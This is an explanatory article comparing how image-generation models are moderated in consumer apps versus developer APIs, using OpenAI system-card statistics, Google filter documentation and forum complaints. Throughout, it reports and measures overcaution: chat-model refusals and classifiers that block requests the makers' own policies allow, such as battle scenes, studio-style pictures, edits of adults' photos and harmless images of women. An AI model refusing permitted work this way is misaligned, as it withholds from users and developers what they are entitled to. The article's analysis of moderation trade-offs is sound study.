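# Safety defaults for the same image model in a consumer app and in a developer API

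## What stands between a prompt and an image

An image generator is a computer model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many also edit pictures that people upload. The company that trains such a model usually offers it in several places. For example, OpenAI builds its image model into ChatGPT and also sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies send requests to the model from their own software and pay by use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week across the two.

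A "surface" is any place where people reach a model, such as an app, a website, a social network or an API. A consumer app is a finished product that the model's maker offers to the public. An API adds another party, the developer, who builds a product on it and chooses the settings. The end user is whoever types the request, in either the maker's app or the developer's product. Makers moderate their surfaces differently, so the same request can produce an image on one and an error message on another, even when both use the same model.

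### The surfaces and their current names

| Maker | Consumer app | Developer API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | OpenAI API (Image API and Responses API) |
| Google | Gemini app | Gemini API; Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
| xAI | Grok app; Grok on the social network X | xAI API |

Google has two entries in the last column because it sells developer access through two services. One is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which belongs to Google Cloud, the company's business arm. The platform absorbed the older Vertex AI on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The other is the Gemini API, which is outside Google Cloud and has its own terms of service, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*.

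Model names change faster than product names. In September 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5, which developers reach as two models, `gpt-image-2.5-sunburst` and `gpt-image-2.5-flare`. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, already lists a 2.6 version of Flare, a name that does not appear in OpenAI's September guide. Google markets its image models as Nano Banana. Tack (2026) announced for the company that Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro became generally available to Google Cloud customers on 28 May 2026. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a newer version reached Google Pics, the company's image editor, in November. The current model in xAI's developer documentation is `grok-imagine-image-2.0`.

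### One battle scene, layer by layer

Suppose a publisher wants a history book illustration of a field after a cavalry charge, with wounded soldiers and dead horses. The request is harmless, but the picture has much in common with those a violence filter is meant to block.

The first thing between a prompt and an image is the account, which in a consumer app may include the user's age. When Google opened Gemini's image generation to under-18 users of Workspace, its office software, it barred them from uploading pictures to work from and added filters for material unsuitable for their age. On an API, the account is the developer's, and the provider often knows little about the person typing, so it checks the developer instead. OpenAI, for example, warns developers in its guide *Image generation* that they may have to verify their organization before using its image models.

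In ChatGPT, the prompt then goes to the language model that holds the conversation. This model can refuse the request before any image is generated, which is called a chat-model refusal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, lists such policy checks by a language model as the first layer of image moderation. The chat model may also rewrite the request. OpenAI's guide to the image tool that chat models call, also titled *Image generation*, says that the model revises prompts automatically and that developers can read the result in the `revised_prompt` field. A rewrite could tone the battle down or add detail to it, and every later layer works on the new text.

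A developer can often leave the chat model out. OpenAI's Responses API puts one in front of the image model, while its Image API takes the prompt directly. xAI also offers both a tool that a chat model operates and endpoints (addresses for requests) that take a finished prompt. But an API can also force prompt rewriting. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud can't disable it for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model. So the presence of a chat model doesn't reliably distinguish apps from APIs. In 2025, OpenAI tested how much that layer blocks.

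The input filter comes next. It is a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories and gives it a score, and it can block a prompt or an uploaded picture before generation. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which checks uploaded pictures together with the instruction because an edit can be malicious even when neither the picture nor the instruction looks malicious alone.

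If the battle scene passes, the image model draws it. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit and other harmful material in the training data, which shapes what the model is likely to draw. Even if no filter intervenes, the model may produce a tamer battlefield than the publisher had in mind.

An output filter then checks the finished picture before anyone sees it. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the filter can pass one version of the battle and block the next. When OpenAI blocks a developer's request, the developer may learn whether the block came at the input or the output stage, and under which broad category, such as violence. OpenAI advises developers to show end users a generic message. The publisher, using someone else's product, would probably see only that the request had failed.

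OpenAI's results for the whole stack suggest that different categories rely on different layers. Its testers wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, 83.1% of the violence and gore prompts produced a harmless picture, moderation blocked 16.3%, and 0.64% would have shown the user a violating picture. For sexual content, 10.4% produced a harmless picture, moderation blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% would have shown a violating one. OpenAI does not break the figures down by surface. Because every prompt aimed at a violation, the figures also don't measure over-refusal, which means blocking requests that the maker's own policy allows, such as a legitimate battle scene. Measuring that takes a different set of prompts.

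The last layer works after the fact. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated and human review and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. On an API, it is harder to target the person responsible, because one developer account may carry the traffic of thousands of people. On 11 November 2026, Google Cloud made generally available a label that lets developers attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to their requests to Gemini and Veo, Google's video model. Google can then link a violation to one end user and is less likely to act against the developer's whole project.

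### What "the same model" means

Two surfaces run the same model when they use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Everything else in the sequence above can differ, including the account rules, the chat model, either filter and the enforcement afterwards.

Google describes safety filters differently even for its two developer services. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a safety filter on the Gemini API may block either the input or the response. Google Cloud describes the adjustable filters on its own platform as checking only responses.

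Anyone comparing ChatGPT with the API also has to know which model answered in each, because Sunburst and Flare are different models under one product name. In OpenAI's violence test, Flare let through 1.93% of the prompts and Sunburst 0.64%. That difference is probably too small to matter, since the previous model also let through 1.93% and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between it and Sunburst. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Nano Banana 2 launched in the Gemini app in February 2026, it replaced Nano Banana Pro for everyone, but paying subscribers could still regenerate a picture with Pro from a menu. Two people using the same app could therefore get images from different models.

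### One score, two thresholds

Most filters use a classifier to assign a score, then block anything that reaches a threshold set by the provider or the developer.

Suppose a violence classifier gives the battle scene a score of 0.6, meaning a 60% probability that the picture breaks the rules. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The consumer app blocks pictures that score 0.5 or higher, and the API blocks those that score 0.8 or higher. The app therefore withholds the picture and the API delivers it, even though both use the same model weights and classifier.

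The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the scores are accurate, then of 1,000 pictures that score 0.6, about 600 break the rules and 400 do not. The app blocks them all, including the 400 legitimate pictures, while the API shows them all, including the 600 violations. If *p* is the probability of a violation, *S* the harm of showing a violating picture and *B* the harm of blocking a legitimate one, then showing the picture has an expected harm of *p* × *S* and blocking it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *S*). A threshold of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A threshold of 0.8 treats a wrongful block as four times as bad as a wrongful showing, which might suit a publisher's illustration tool but would be odd in an app for children.

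Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives a real example, though for text. The filter sorts scores into four bands: negligible, low, medium and high. In the example, a developer asks a Gemini model for rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The reply scores 0.716 for harassment, which is in the medium band. The filter blocks it because the sample uses the strictest threshold, which blocks scores in the low band or above. The most lenient blocking threshold, which blocks only the high band, would have let the same reply through.

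### Probability and severity

The probability that content breaks a rule differs from the harm it would do if it did. A classifier may assign a very high probability of violence to a picture of a bar fight and a much lower one to a picture of a battlefield full of mutilated bodies, which could be a legitimate history painting, though misjudging the battlefield would be the worse mistake. Google gives the example of two sentences about a robot. The one in which it punches the speaker may score higher for probability than the one in which it slashes the speaker, though most people would call the slashing more severe.

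The formula above accounts for severity through *S*. If showing a violating picture is nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the threshold should fall to 0.1. A filter that uses only probability cannot adjust the threshold this way within a category, because it applies the same cut-off to bruises and mutilation.

The Gemini API blocks on probability alone. On the Agent Platform, the current filter guide for text models describes a default method that blocks content when either its probability or its severity score is high. Under the same "block only high" setting, content with a low probability and a high severity would therefore pass on the Gemini API but be blocked on the platform. However, Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, an older reference page that the company no longer updates, gives probability as the default method. The newer guide is more authoritative, but a careful developer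 would set the method explicitly.

### Policy, default, range and behaviour

People who call one surface "looser" than another may have any of four things in mind.

One safeguard is the maker's written policy on what people may create, which binds developers regardless of what the filters block. Google Cloud lets customers choose filter thresholds to suit their business but still holds them to its acceptable use policy and list of prohibited uses. A developer can therefore lose their account over an image that passed every filter.

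The default is the moderation that applies when nobody changes a setting. For example, Google's adjustable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models. The range of settings is how far a developer can tighten or loosen moderation from that default. It doesn't include the fixed protections, which no customer can switch off, such as Google's block on content that endangers children.

A developer API can have a looser default filter than the maker's consumer app and still offer stricter settings. For example, the app's strict filter might block the publisher's battle scene, while the API, where the filter is off by default, generates it. A second developer might then use the API to build a history app for schools and choose the strictest threshold available. A pupil who asks for the battle there may face a stricter filter than the public does in the maker's own app, even though the written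 policy is the same throughout.

Observed behaviour is what happens when someone sends the request, and no settings page fully predicts it. In the Google forum thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh described turning off every adjustable filter for an earlier Nano Banana model and still receiving stock refusals, sometimes after the text part of the reply had agreed to make the picture. Another user guessed that copyright was the reason, but the refusals could equally have come from the model's training or a fixed filter, and an outsider can't tell which. Behaviour can also change over time. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on another Google forum, a user who makes fashion images complained that an image safety filter had begun to block whole categories of clothing that it used to allow. Both are single complaints with no counts, so they show that behaviour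 can differ from what the settings suggest, but not how often.

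## OpenAI's 2025 test with and without the chat model

OpenAI has published one test that separates the chat model's refusals from the filters behind it. The results are in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for image generation in GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images. The feature launched on 25 March 2025. The addendum gives scores for the same test prompts with and without the refusals. With the refusals, the system produced fewer forbidden images. It also turned down many more requests that OpenAI's policy allowed, at least on prompts that probed the limits of that policy.

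### The layers under test

The older DALL·E models were separate image generators, but OpenAI built this one into GPT-4o itself. OpenAI still separated deciding whether to make an image from making it. The chat model could refuse to start the image tool, and it learned when to refuse during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

OpenAI placed two filters behind the chat model. The input filter, which OpenAI calls prompt blocking, used text and image classifiers. The output filter, which it calls output blocking, combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a "reasoning monitor", a model that takes in both text and images and that OpenAI trained specifically on its content policies. OpenAI refers to the two filters collectively as "system mitigations".

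The test therefore compares the filters alone with the filters plus the chat model's refusals. OpenAI does not explain how it removed the refusals. It may have forced the chat model to call the image tool, or it may have run only the filters on stored conversations. It also does not say whether the chat model still rewrote prompts when it could not refuse them, which could also have changed the results.

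### Three sets of prompts, two scores

The first set came from external red teaming, in which people outside the company try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI recruited testers from its own network and from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing, and let them try any trick they could think of. It then built an automated test from thousands of their conversations and reran its safety system on those conversations.

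For the second set, OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded pictures, from the text of its policies. This automated red teaming covered each part of the policy more thoroughly than human testers could. The third set consisted of text prompts from different safety categories, which OpenAI describes as "reflecting real-world scenarios". OpenAI does not give the size of this set.

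Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. `not_unsafe` is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the policy, and `not_overrefuse` is the share in which it did not refuse a request that the policy allowed. Subtracting each score from 1 gives an error rate.

| Prompts | Layers | `not_unsafe` | `not_overrefuse` | Forbidden output | Allowed request refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
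| External red teaming | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| External red teaming | Filters and chat-model refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Automated red teaming | Filters and chat-model refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters and chat-model refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 | 6.8% | 0.7% |

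### What the refusals bought and what they cost

With the filters alone, 45 of every 1,000 conversations by external red teamers ended in forbidden output and 59 in a wrongful refusal. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden output fell to 29 per 1,000 and wrongful refusals rose to 144. The chat model thus prevented 16 violations per 1,000 conversations and added 85 wrongful refusals, slightly more than five for each violation prevented. In the automated set, it prevented 6 violations per 1,000 and added 69 wrongful refusals, between eleven and twelve for each violation prevented.

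These ratios assume that OpenAI divided both kinds of error by the same total, which it does not confirm. If it calculated over-refusal only on the allowed requests, the number of over-refusals per violation prevented would depend on how many of the test prompts were allowed.

The figures count only the chat model's refusals that changed the result, so they don't show that it mostly refuses the wrong things. They exclude its refusals of forbidden requests that the filters would have stopped anyway. The filters already caught most of the violations, so the chat model had few left to prevent, but it could still wrongly refuse any allowed request that the filters passed.

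With the harms *S* and *B* from the threshold formula, the refusals are worth having on the external set when 1.6 × *S* is greater than 8.5 × *B*, which means a violation has to be at least 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. On the automated set, it has to be at least 11.5 times as bad. A company that considers violations nine times as bad would want the chat model's refusals based on the human testers' results, but not based on the synthetic conversations. I would treat both thresholds as approximate, since they come from rounded scores.

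On the real-world prompts, by contrast, the refusals prevented 3 violations per 1,000 and added 3 wrongful refusals, changes so small that they may be noise. Someone who asks for ordinary pictures would therefore hardly notice whether a chat model came before the filters, but a user whose requests come close to breaking the policy, like the publisher with the battlefield, probably would.

Oddly, this set's rate of forbidden output, about 7%, is higher than in either of the sets designed to provoke violations. OpenAI chose the prompts from across its safety categories, so sensitive requests are probably much more common in the set than in everyday traffic. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules.

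### Violence, where both effects are largest

OpenAI also splits the red-teaming results by subject, this time with sample sizes. An automated grader judged the responses. In the table, the number before each arrow is the error rate with the filters alone, and the number after it is the error rate when the chat model's refusals are included.

| Subject | Prompts | Examples | Forbidden output | Allowed request refused |
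|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | Human | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | Automated | 1,627 | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |
| Erotic content | Human | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Erotic content | Automated | 927 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | Human | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
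| Instructions for illicit activities | Automated | 309 | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

On the human testers' violent, abusive or hateful prompts, the chat model cut forbidden output by almost half and more than doubled wrongful refusals. Both changes are the largest in the table. If both rates cover all 1,266 examples, there were about 48 fewer violations and 154 more wrongful refusals. That is about three additional wrongful refusals for each violation prevented, compared with five across the whole external set.

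This subject is hard partly because of OpenAI's policy, which generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional settings but aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in certain contexts. It also allowed hateful symbols in a critical or educational setting if the picture did not endorse extremism. A chat model has to decide before the picture exists, and only the output filter can check the result. A request for wounded cavalrymen could produce a muted oil painting or something close to a war photograph.

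The chat model's safety training may also have been out of date. OpenAI had just adopted a more permissive approach to borderline violence than it took with DALL·E. It trained the reasoning monitor specifically on its content policies, while the chat model's refusals came from broader safety training. This is a guess, but ChatGPT did refuse some requests at the time that OpenAI meant to allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused, on copyright grounds, to make pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli, although OpenAI's rules permitted studio styles.

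The same article explains why OpenAI considered such refusals a drawback. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behavior there, argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create. As an example, she said that earlier rules had blocked requests to make a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavier was offensive.

The evidence on the other subjects is weaker. On the human testers' erotic prompts, the drop in forbidden output is about three examples out of 364. The figure of 0.999 for the 25 human examples on illicit activities can't be a simple share of 25, which would move in steps of four percentage points. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs, or the sample size may be a misprint. Either way, the row can't show that the chat model makes no difference to such requests.

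### Which requests pass through a chat model

The test matters for comparing the app and the API because developers can leave out the chat model by using the Image API. The Responses API doesn't allow this, because a call must name a general language model, which OpenAI calls a mainline model, and can't name an image model instead.

That language model decides when and how to generate an image, and it can use earlier turns of the conversation. The developer pays for using the model as well as for the image. For a shop that needs one product picture from one finished prompt, the Image API is simpler and cheaper, regardless of how it affects refusals. OpenAI recommends it for single images.

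The Responses API may not behave like ChatGPT. The developer chooses the mainline model, and two models that use the same image generator may refuse different requests before the generator receives them. Developers can also set `tool_choice` to require the model to call the image tool. OpenAI does not say whether the model can still refuse in that case. OpenAI's filters check all prompts and generated images on both APIs.

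OpenAI published the card on 25 March, four weeks before the API launch, which complicates the link between the launch and the 2025 test. On 23 April, OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) announced that developers could use the model as `gpt-image-1`. It was initially available only through the Image API, and OpenAI promised support in the Responses API "soon". The programmer and blogger Willison wrote in *OpenAI*, a post on the announcement, that he had expected the model to arrive in one of the company's conversational APIs. OpenAI instead added it to the endpoint developers had previously used for DALL·E.

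OpenAI did not label the rows by surface, and it finished the card before the API version existed. Treating the "filters only" rows as results for the Image API and the rows with refusals as results for ChatGPT is therefore an inference. If it is correct, a developer in 2025 would have had wrongful refusals on 5.9% of the external testers' prompts and a ChatGPT user on 14.4%, while forbidden output would have been more common for the developer, at 4.5% against 2.9%.

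However, OpenAI also wrote in the card that the primary chat model was the first line of defense "in ChatGPT and the API". The company may have had a conversational API in mind, like the one Willison expected, or it may have meant to run a language model behind the Image API, hidden from developers. The April announcement doesn't make clear which it meant. OpenAI claimed there that `gpt-image-1` had the same safety guardrails as image generation in ChatGPT, but it named only safeguards against harmful images and the metadata that marks a picture as AI-generated. It did not mention chat-model refusals. It also let developers choose less restrictive filtering, so the guardrails were not identical in every respect.

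Another reason for caution is that the red-teaming sets consisted of conversations, while an Image API call carries a single prompt and any pictures to edit. Earlier messages can make a request look more or less harmful than it would alone. It is still reasonable to infer that the API refuses fewer requests than the app, because without a chat model it lacks one possible source of refusals. The 2025 figures can only suggest how large that difference is.

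### Policy checks in the 2026 versions

OpenAI has since changed its description of the first layer. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, attributes the refusals before generation to safety classifiers. The September card for Images 2.5 attributes them to policy checks by a language model and mentions special-purpose safety prompts. That language model might be the chat model, as in 2025. It might equally be a separate model that only checks requests, which OpenAI could run on Image API calls as easily as in ChatGPT.

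Neither the two 2026 cards nor OpenAI's two developer guides to image generation state that these checks run on direct API calls, but there are hints that they do. The September card presents the checks as part of the protection of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the model that developers name in their calls, and OpenAI tells developers that it filters every prompt. But that could refer to the ordinary input filter. OpenAI's error messages don't settle the question either, because a language model's refusal could appear in them as a block at the input stage.

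The September card lists ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding product) and the API as the places where OpenAI's invisible watermark applies, but it gives no such list for the policy checks. The wording slightly favors the reading that the checks run on every surface, but a developer could not rely on that. If the checks do run on direct calls, the Image API now has a layer similar to the chat model's refusals and may have some of the same wrongful refusals. Neither 2026 card reports an over-refusal rate that would show whether it does.

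A language model can also prevent a forbidden image without refusing. In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, the model reasons and uses tools before it makes a picture, and OpenAI trained it to turn an adversarial request into a safe one. Before any blocking, 6.7% of the images generated in this mode from prompts meant to break the rules were violations, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The publisher might therefore get a picture of a battlefield without wounded soldiers. The 2025 over-refusal score would probably not count this, because the system delivered an image.

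These descriptions apply to versions up to 2.5. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on 4 November 2026, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version.

### Limits for minors

Some protections in the 2025 card depended on the user's age. For users it believed to be under 18, OpenAI tried to limit several categories of age-inappropriate images and added protections against self-harm and extremist content. It barred children under 13 from its products. The company does not break down its test results by age, so the error rates above may understate how often the system wrongly refused teenagers' requests.

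Other protections depended on who was in the picture. OpenAI scanned uploads and generated images for child sexual abuse material, both for its own users and for API and enterprise customers. At launch it also prohibited edits to realistic pictures of children, and it enforced this rule with a classifier that sorted uploads by whether they showed a realistic adult, a realistic child or no realistic person.

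OpenAI set this classifier to label doubtful cases as "child". In a test on almost 4,000 images, it correctly labeled 97% of the realistic children but only 77.6% of the realistic adults, and about one in five of the images it labeled as children showed something else. ChatGPT could therefore refuse to edit a young-looking adult's photo of themselves. This is also over-refusal, but it comes from a filter, so leaving out the chat model would not prevent it.

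OpenAI often knows little about the person typing a prompt through its API, and the default moderation setting there applies to everyone. OpenAI describes this setting as limiting "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content", the same words it used in 2025 for the limits on users under 18.

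## The moderation setting in OpenAI's image API

Developers can set the filtering level for each request with the optional `moderation` parameter, which OpenAI introduced with `gpt-image-1` in April 2025. The default is `auto`, and developers can change it to `low`, which OpenAI describes only as "less restrictive filtering".

The setting has only two values, and the default is the stricter one. A developer who wants a tighter filter, for example in a drawing app for schools, has to add one. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that classifies text and images, and the developer decides what to do with the results.

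`low` doesn't switch moderation off, because OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images at either value. OpenAI doesn't explain which categories `low` relaxes or by how much. *Create image*, OpenAI's reference page for the endpoint, describes the parameter as setting the moderation level "for images generated by the GPT image models". That may mean `low` relaxes only the output filter, or the phrase may loosely describe the whole process. The publisher with the battlefield can't tell whether `low` would help, because the "certain categories" that `auto` limits could include violence or could be mostly sexual.

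### Which ChatGPT setting `auto` resembles

OpenAI claimed at launch that the API had the same guardrails as ChatGPT, without specifying which ChatGPT users it meant. OpenAI set extra limits for minors, so the API default could match the ChatGPT guardrails for adults, those for teenagers, or neither.

The launch announcement suggests that `auto` matches ChatGPT's filter for adults. In it, OpenAI described `auto` as "standard filtering" right after the claim about shared guardrails, and did not mention age. If so, `low` is looser than ChatGPT's adult filter, and a developer's product can show pictures that ChatGPT withholds from everyone.

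OpenAI's current guide suggests the opposite, because its phrase "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content" resembles the 2025 limits for minors. If this reading is right, `auto` treats every end user as a possible teenager, and `low` is closer to what an adult gets in ChatGPT. That default would make sense for a provider that often doesn't know who is typing, but an adult using a developer's product at the default would face a stricter filter than in ChatGPT.

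The wording about age is more specific than "standard filtering", so the second reading seems somewhat more likely, but this is weak evidence. "Certain categories" could mean different categories in the two documents. The guide also describes models from September 2026, almost eighteen months after the 2025 card, and OpenAI may have changed the filter since then, or only its description. Neither document equates `auto` with a particular setting in ChatGPT.

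The documentation establishes that `low` is looser than `auto`, but it doesn't compare either setting with ChatGPT. Even if one of them matched ChatGPT's filters exactly, the app could still be stricter than a direct API call because the chat model can also refuse requests.

### Five generations of models, two values

OpenAI has replaced its image models several times since 2025 but kept the two values and the default.

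| Model | First version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-image-1` | 23 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| `gpt-image-1.5` | 16 December 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| `gpt-image-2` | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| `gpt-image-2.5-sunburst` and `gpt-image-2.5-flare` | 8 September 2026 | None announced by 18 November 2026 |
| `gpt-image-2.6-sunburst` and `gpt-image-2.6-flare` | 4 November 2026 | None announced by 18 November 2026 |

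The dates for the 2.5 and 2.6 models come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, and those for `gpt-image-1.5` and `gpt-image-2` come from the labels of their dated versions. The later shutdown dates are in OpenAI's model retirement schedule.

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* announced that `gpt-image-1`, the model that introduced the setting, would shut down on 23 October 2026, exactly eighteen months after its launch. OpenAI has since confirmed on its reference page that the shutdown took place on that date.

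OpenAI has probably changed the filters behind these values, though it has kept their names. In the card for Images 2.5, it reports that it has continuously improved its safety classifier and safety policies. A prompt that passed at `low` in 2025 may therefore have failed the next year, even if the developer hadn't changed the code.

Because of the retirements, nobody can rerun a 2025 comparison on `gpt-image-1` through OpenAI's standard API, and the same will be true of `gpt-image-2` from February 2027. OpenAI's schedule also gives 1 December 2026 as the last day for `chatgpt-image-latest`. Its name suggests that it tracked the image model in ChatGPT, which would have made it useful for comparing the app and the API on the same model. The recommended replacements are the two 2.6 models, which developers have to choose by name.

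### What a blocked developer learns

When a filter blocks a request, the API returns an error with the code `moderation_blocked`. The error may also include a `moderation_details` object with two fields. The first gives the stage of the block, which is `input` for the prompt or an uploaded picture, `output` for the generated picture or a later check, and in rare cases `unknown`. The second lists broad categories such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence.

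If the publisher's software receives `output` and `violence` for the battlefield request, the developer knows that the prompt passed the input filter and the problem was in the generated image. A value of `input` would mean that the request was stopped before an image was generated. ChatGPT users don't receive this object and depend on whatever explanation the app gives.

The developer still doesn't learn how close the decision was, because OpenAI deliberately leaves out its internal labels and scores. In Google's stubbed-toe example, the developer could see the score and work out which threshold would have let the reply through. An OpenAI developer can only resend the request at `low`, and if the result changes, the reason may be that the model generated a different picture rather than that the setting changed.

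OpenAI suggests using the details for logs, customer support and "light remediation hints". Its sample code advises removing abusive language after a harassment block, and changing the prompt and trying again after a block at the output stage. How much an end user learns about a block therefore depends on the developer.

Error counts can also miss some failures. In the Responses API, a refusal by the chat model may arrive as ordinary text instead of an error. One developer reported in the forum thread *API Issue* that a request for several pictures sometimes returns fewer, with no explanation.

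### What OpenAI learns about the people behind a request

OpenAI may require organization verification for access to the image models, as it has told developers since the launch of `gpt-image-1`. Verification checks the company that holds the account, so it doesn't establish the age of that company's customers. OpenAI's guide mentions no further approval for the `low` setting, so a developer with access can apparently switch to it by changing one word in the request.

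OpenAI offers an optional field called `safety_identifier` to tell end users apart. It can hold up to 128 characters, and OpenAI recommends filling it with a hash of the person's username or email address, which is a code that doesn't reveal the original. The field replaces an older one called `user`, which still works. OpenAI uses the identifier to monitor safety and detect abuse, and doesn't say it changes how strictly the filter treats a request.

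In June 2026, OpenAI added a dashboard where developers can see blocked requests by identifier. OpenAI's description mentions only requests to the Responses API, so blocks on direct Image API calls may not appear there. Developers choose the identifier themselves, and in the forum thread's example request, the older field contains a generic label for an image editor. If a developer sends the same label for every customer, OpenAI can't use it to tell which customer broke the rules.

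### The test results for 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 has the latest figures discussed here on how often violating images get past the whole safety stack. The table gives the share of prompts, all designed to provoke a violation, that would have led to the user seeing a violating image.

| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
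| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political content | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. OpenAI compared each new model with Images 2.0 on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes.

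OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, but it can be guessed from the percentages. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with one violating picture for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. If so, the apparent drop of three quarters from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is a difference of three pictures. Even if the two models differed on only those three prompts, all in Sunburst's favor, a result this one-sided would have a 25% probability of occurring by chance (2 × (1/2)³). The extremism percentages are consistent with only 39 prompts, in which case 2.56% would be a single picture. The increase for wrongdoing is consistent with one or two more pictures out of 245.

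OpenAI also does not report these results separately for ChatGPT and the API, or for `auto` and `low`. It says only that the findings apply to "the model and safeguard configurations evaluated", without describing those configurations. The 1.09% for Sunburst could come from the default setting, from `low`, or from ChatGPT.

If the 1.09% figure was measured at `auto`, the figure at `low` could be almost anywhere between 1.09% and 23%. It would reach the upper limit if `low` let through all of the 21.9% of requests that the stack blocked and each one produced a violation. The real figure is presumably much closer to the lower limit, since `low` still filters, but the card doesn't provide enough information to narrow the range.

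### How much depends on each filter

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) allows a tighter estimate for Images 2.0 because it reports what each filter would have caught on its own. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures in standard mode from prompts meant to break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of those 685 its prompt filter and its image filter would each have stopped. It did the same for thinking mode, with 6,944 pictures.

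The counts show how many violations would have reached the user with one filter missing:

| Filters running | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter and image filter | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |
| Image filter only | 87 (2.8%) | 107 (1.5%) |
| Prompt filter only | 156 (5.0%) | 242 (3.5%) |
| Neither | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |

The two filters overlap heavily, so removing one lets through fewer violations than its catch rate suggests. In standard mode, the prompt filter catches 77.2% of the violations, but the image filter also catches all but 60 of those. If OpenAI ran the test at `auto` and `low` loosens only the image filter, `low` can let through at most 5.0% of these prompts, the figure with no image filter at all. If `low` loosens only the prompt filter, the limit is 2.8%. These limits apply to OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts, and typical requests would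 contain far fewer violations.

The filters matter less in thinking mode, because the model turns more of the forbidden requests into harmless pictures before any filter checks them. The two filters together catch 87.5% of violations in thinking mode and 96.1% in standard mode. But thinking mode produces fewer violations, so the share of all generated pictures that break the rules and reach the user is about the same, at 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode. A surface that uses thinking mode could therefore be safer than one that doesn't, even at the same `moderation` value.

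These figures are not directly comparable with the September ones. In April, Images 2.0 let through 27 violations in 3,112 pictures, or 0.9%. In September, when it served as the baseline, the same model let through 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it says in the September card that it had studied how harms appear in actual use and changed its evaluation accordingly. The prompts or the grading may therefore have become stricter, which could nearly double the measured rate without any change in the model.

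*Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and the API combined, with no separate figure for the API. It is therefore unclear how many images the API's default moderation setting affects.

### Developers who found `low` stricter than ChatGPT

In 2026, developers complained on OpenAI's forum that the API was stricter than ChatGPT, even with moderation set to `low`. The developer who opened the thread *API Issue*, about `gpt-image-2`, had asked for six pictures of women in a harmless scene at that setting and received only an error, with the stage `output` and the category `sexual`. When the developer pasted the same text into ChatGPT, it made the picture. Another participant described the same pattern with everyday scenes. A third had never had the problem but uses only the API, so that experience can't show whether ChatGPT is more lenient.

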